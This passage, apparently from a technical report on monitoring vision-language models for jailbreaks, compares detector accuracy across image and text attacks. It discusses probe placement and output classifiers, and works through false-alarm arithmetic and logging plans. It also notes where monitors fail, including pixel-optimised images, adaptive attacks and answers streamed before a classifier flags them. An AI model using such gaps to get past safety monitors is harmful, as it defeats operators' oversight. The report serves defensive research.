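| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

In all three models, the detector did worse on FigStep's instructions when they were in images than when they were typed, although the harmless inputs used for comparison also differed. In a separate test on the FigStep images, the detector's AUC depended heavily on which layers it used. It was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 (no better than guessing) with all layers except the selected ones.

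Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked later for jailbreak prompts than for direct requests, and later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. They conclude that the extra step from picture to language weakens early safety detection, which would lend some support to the skipped-processing explanation. But direct requests with a matching image produced a strong refusal signal across the layers, so an image alone doesn't cause the delay, and the jailbreaks' indirect wording probably matters more.

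An AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise. If the scores for harmful and harmless inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 would detect only 37% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting 95% at that rate would require an AUC of about 0.9975, which HiddenDetect approached only for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a detector on pixel-optimised images, which the tests above did not include. This detector also reads LLaVA's inner layers, and it was trained without examples of attacks. Its AUC was 1.000 for the adversarial images of Qi and colleagues and at least 0.9997 for each of four other attacks. An adapted version of GradSafe, an older detector, also reached 1.000 on an attack that encrypts the request across text and image, but only 0.768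 on Qi's images. On another attack, UMK, it scored 0.056, which means it nearly always ranked the attack as safer than the harmless inputs. A detector that catches disguised requests may therefore miss optimised images. Monitors can also become less effective when attackers optimise against them, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

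#### Where to put the probe

A probe has to come after the layer where the harmful content enters, so a probe at layer 4 can't detect a picture inserted at layer 8. The content may also not reach the last position until well after it enters the model, as seems to happen in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A probe on that position would have little to detect in earlier layers.

The best layer also depends on what the probe should detect. HiddenDetect detects signs of a coming refusal, so it may miss a request that the model recognises as harmful but is about to answer. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests could catch such a request. Weng and colleagues found that, in eight text models, combining a recognition score with a refusal-writing score produced fewer errors overall than using either alone. Nobody seems to have tried the combination on images.

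### Reading the answer

An output classifier works on ordinary words, however the request entered the model. If a model explains how to build a bomb, the classifier can detect the explanation whether the user sent a photograph, a noisy embedding or another model's cache. Output classifiers are therefore the most general backstop against injected vectors.

An output monitor still needs access to what the user sent. For example, "Connect the left wire to the second terminal" is harmless if the user's photograph shows a doorbell but dangerous if it shows a bomb. A text-only classifier may also miss answers given as a point or box on the image. The command in Bailey and colleagues' leak attack need not contain any harmful-sounding words, so the monitor must compare the action with what the user asked for.

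Images that alter what a model perceives are hard for an output classifier to catch, because the model's mistaken description may contain nothing harmful. A service that displays words as the model generates them may also show part of a dangerous answer before the classifier flags it.

### A million images a day

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, ten of them hostile, and its monitor detects 95% of hostile images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. On an average day it catches 9.5 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. With π as the share of hostile images, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

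πd / [πd + (1 − π)f] = 9.5 / 10,009 ≈ 0.1%

or about one in 1,050. At two minutes per alarm, people would need more than 330 hours a day to review them.

If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, applying it only to the flagged images leaves about 100 false alarms and 9.0 real attacks. One alarm in 12 is then real, and the review takes less than four hours. On average, the second check misses half an attack a day that the first had caught. If the service instead acted when either check raised an alarm, it would catch 9.98 of the ten attacks but flag about 19,900 innocent images.

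It is hard to build two checks whose mistakes are independent. If both react to museum photographs of weapons, the second might flag 30% of the innocent images that the first flagged, leaving 3,000 of the original 10,000 false alarms. Two probes on the same hidden state probably share many of their mistakes. A guard model with its own encoder should share fewer with a classifier run on the answer, because the two use different evidence.

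When false alarms are common, operators can respond to an alarm by passing the request to a slower check, which does an innocent user little harm compared with suspending the account. Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks when they set their thresholds, counting errors on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Even so, their selected probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests.

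### What to log and test

Each entry point needs its own records, because a monitor at one of them may receive nothing from another.

| Entry point | What to log | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Token numbers and a checksum of the embedding table | The same harmful requests alone, with a blank image and with an optimised image |
| Image or sound through an adapter | A fingerprint of the file, the encoder and adapter versions, vector lengths and Mahalanobis distances | Harmful photographs, drawn words and recordings, with harmless inputs that look or sound similar |
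| Later layers | The entry layer and distances from normal states at that layer | Harmful content at each entry separately, with probes after the last one |
| Cross-attention | The image's keys and values, and how much attention the text pays them | Harmless questions that become harmful only with the picture |
| Shared KV cache | Which model and weights produced it, and from what input | The same request as text and as a cache |
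| Vectors sent by users | The sender and the complete vectors | Random noise and vectors far from any normal input |

The reference values need updating whenever the encoder or adapter changes, since a new adapter changes what counts as normal. LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens for one image fill 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number, so complete records for a million images a day would take up 4.7 terabytes. Storing only one length and one distance per token would reduce that to about 2.3 gigabytes. Researchers have partly reconstructed input text from hidden states, so hidden states need the same protection as users' messages.

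Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate takes far more harmless examples than most studies use. If a monitor flags none of n harmless inputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. MM-Vet v2, the source of the harmless images in Verma and colleagues' training set, has 517 examples. A monitor that flagged none of 517 harmless images could still wrongly flag about 0.6% of ordinary images. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. These inputs should come from the service's real traffic, including the medical scans, news photographs and museum pictures that a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake.
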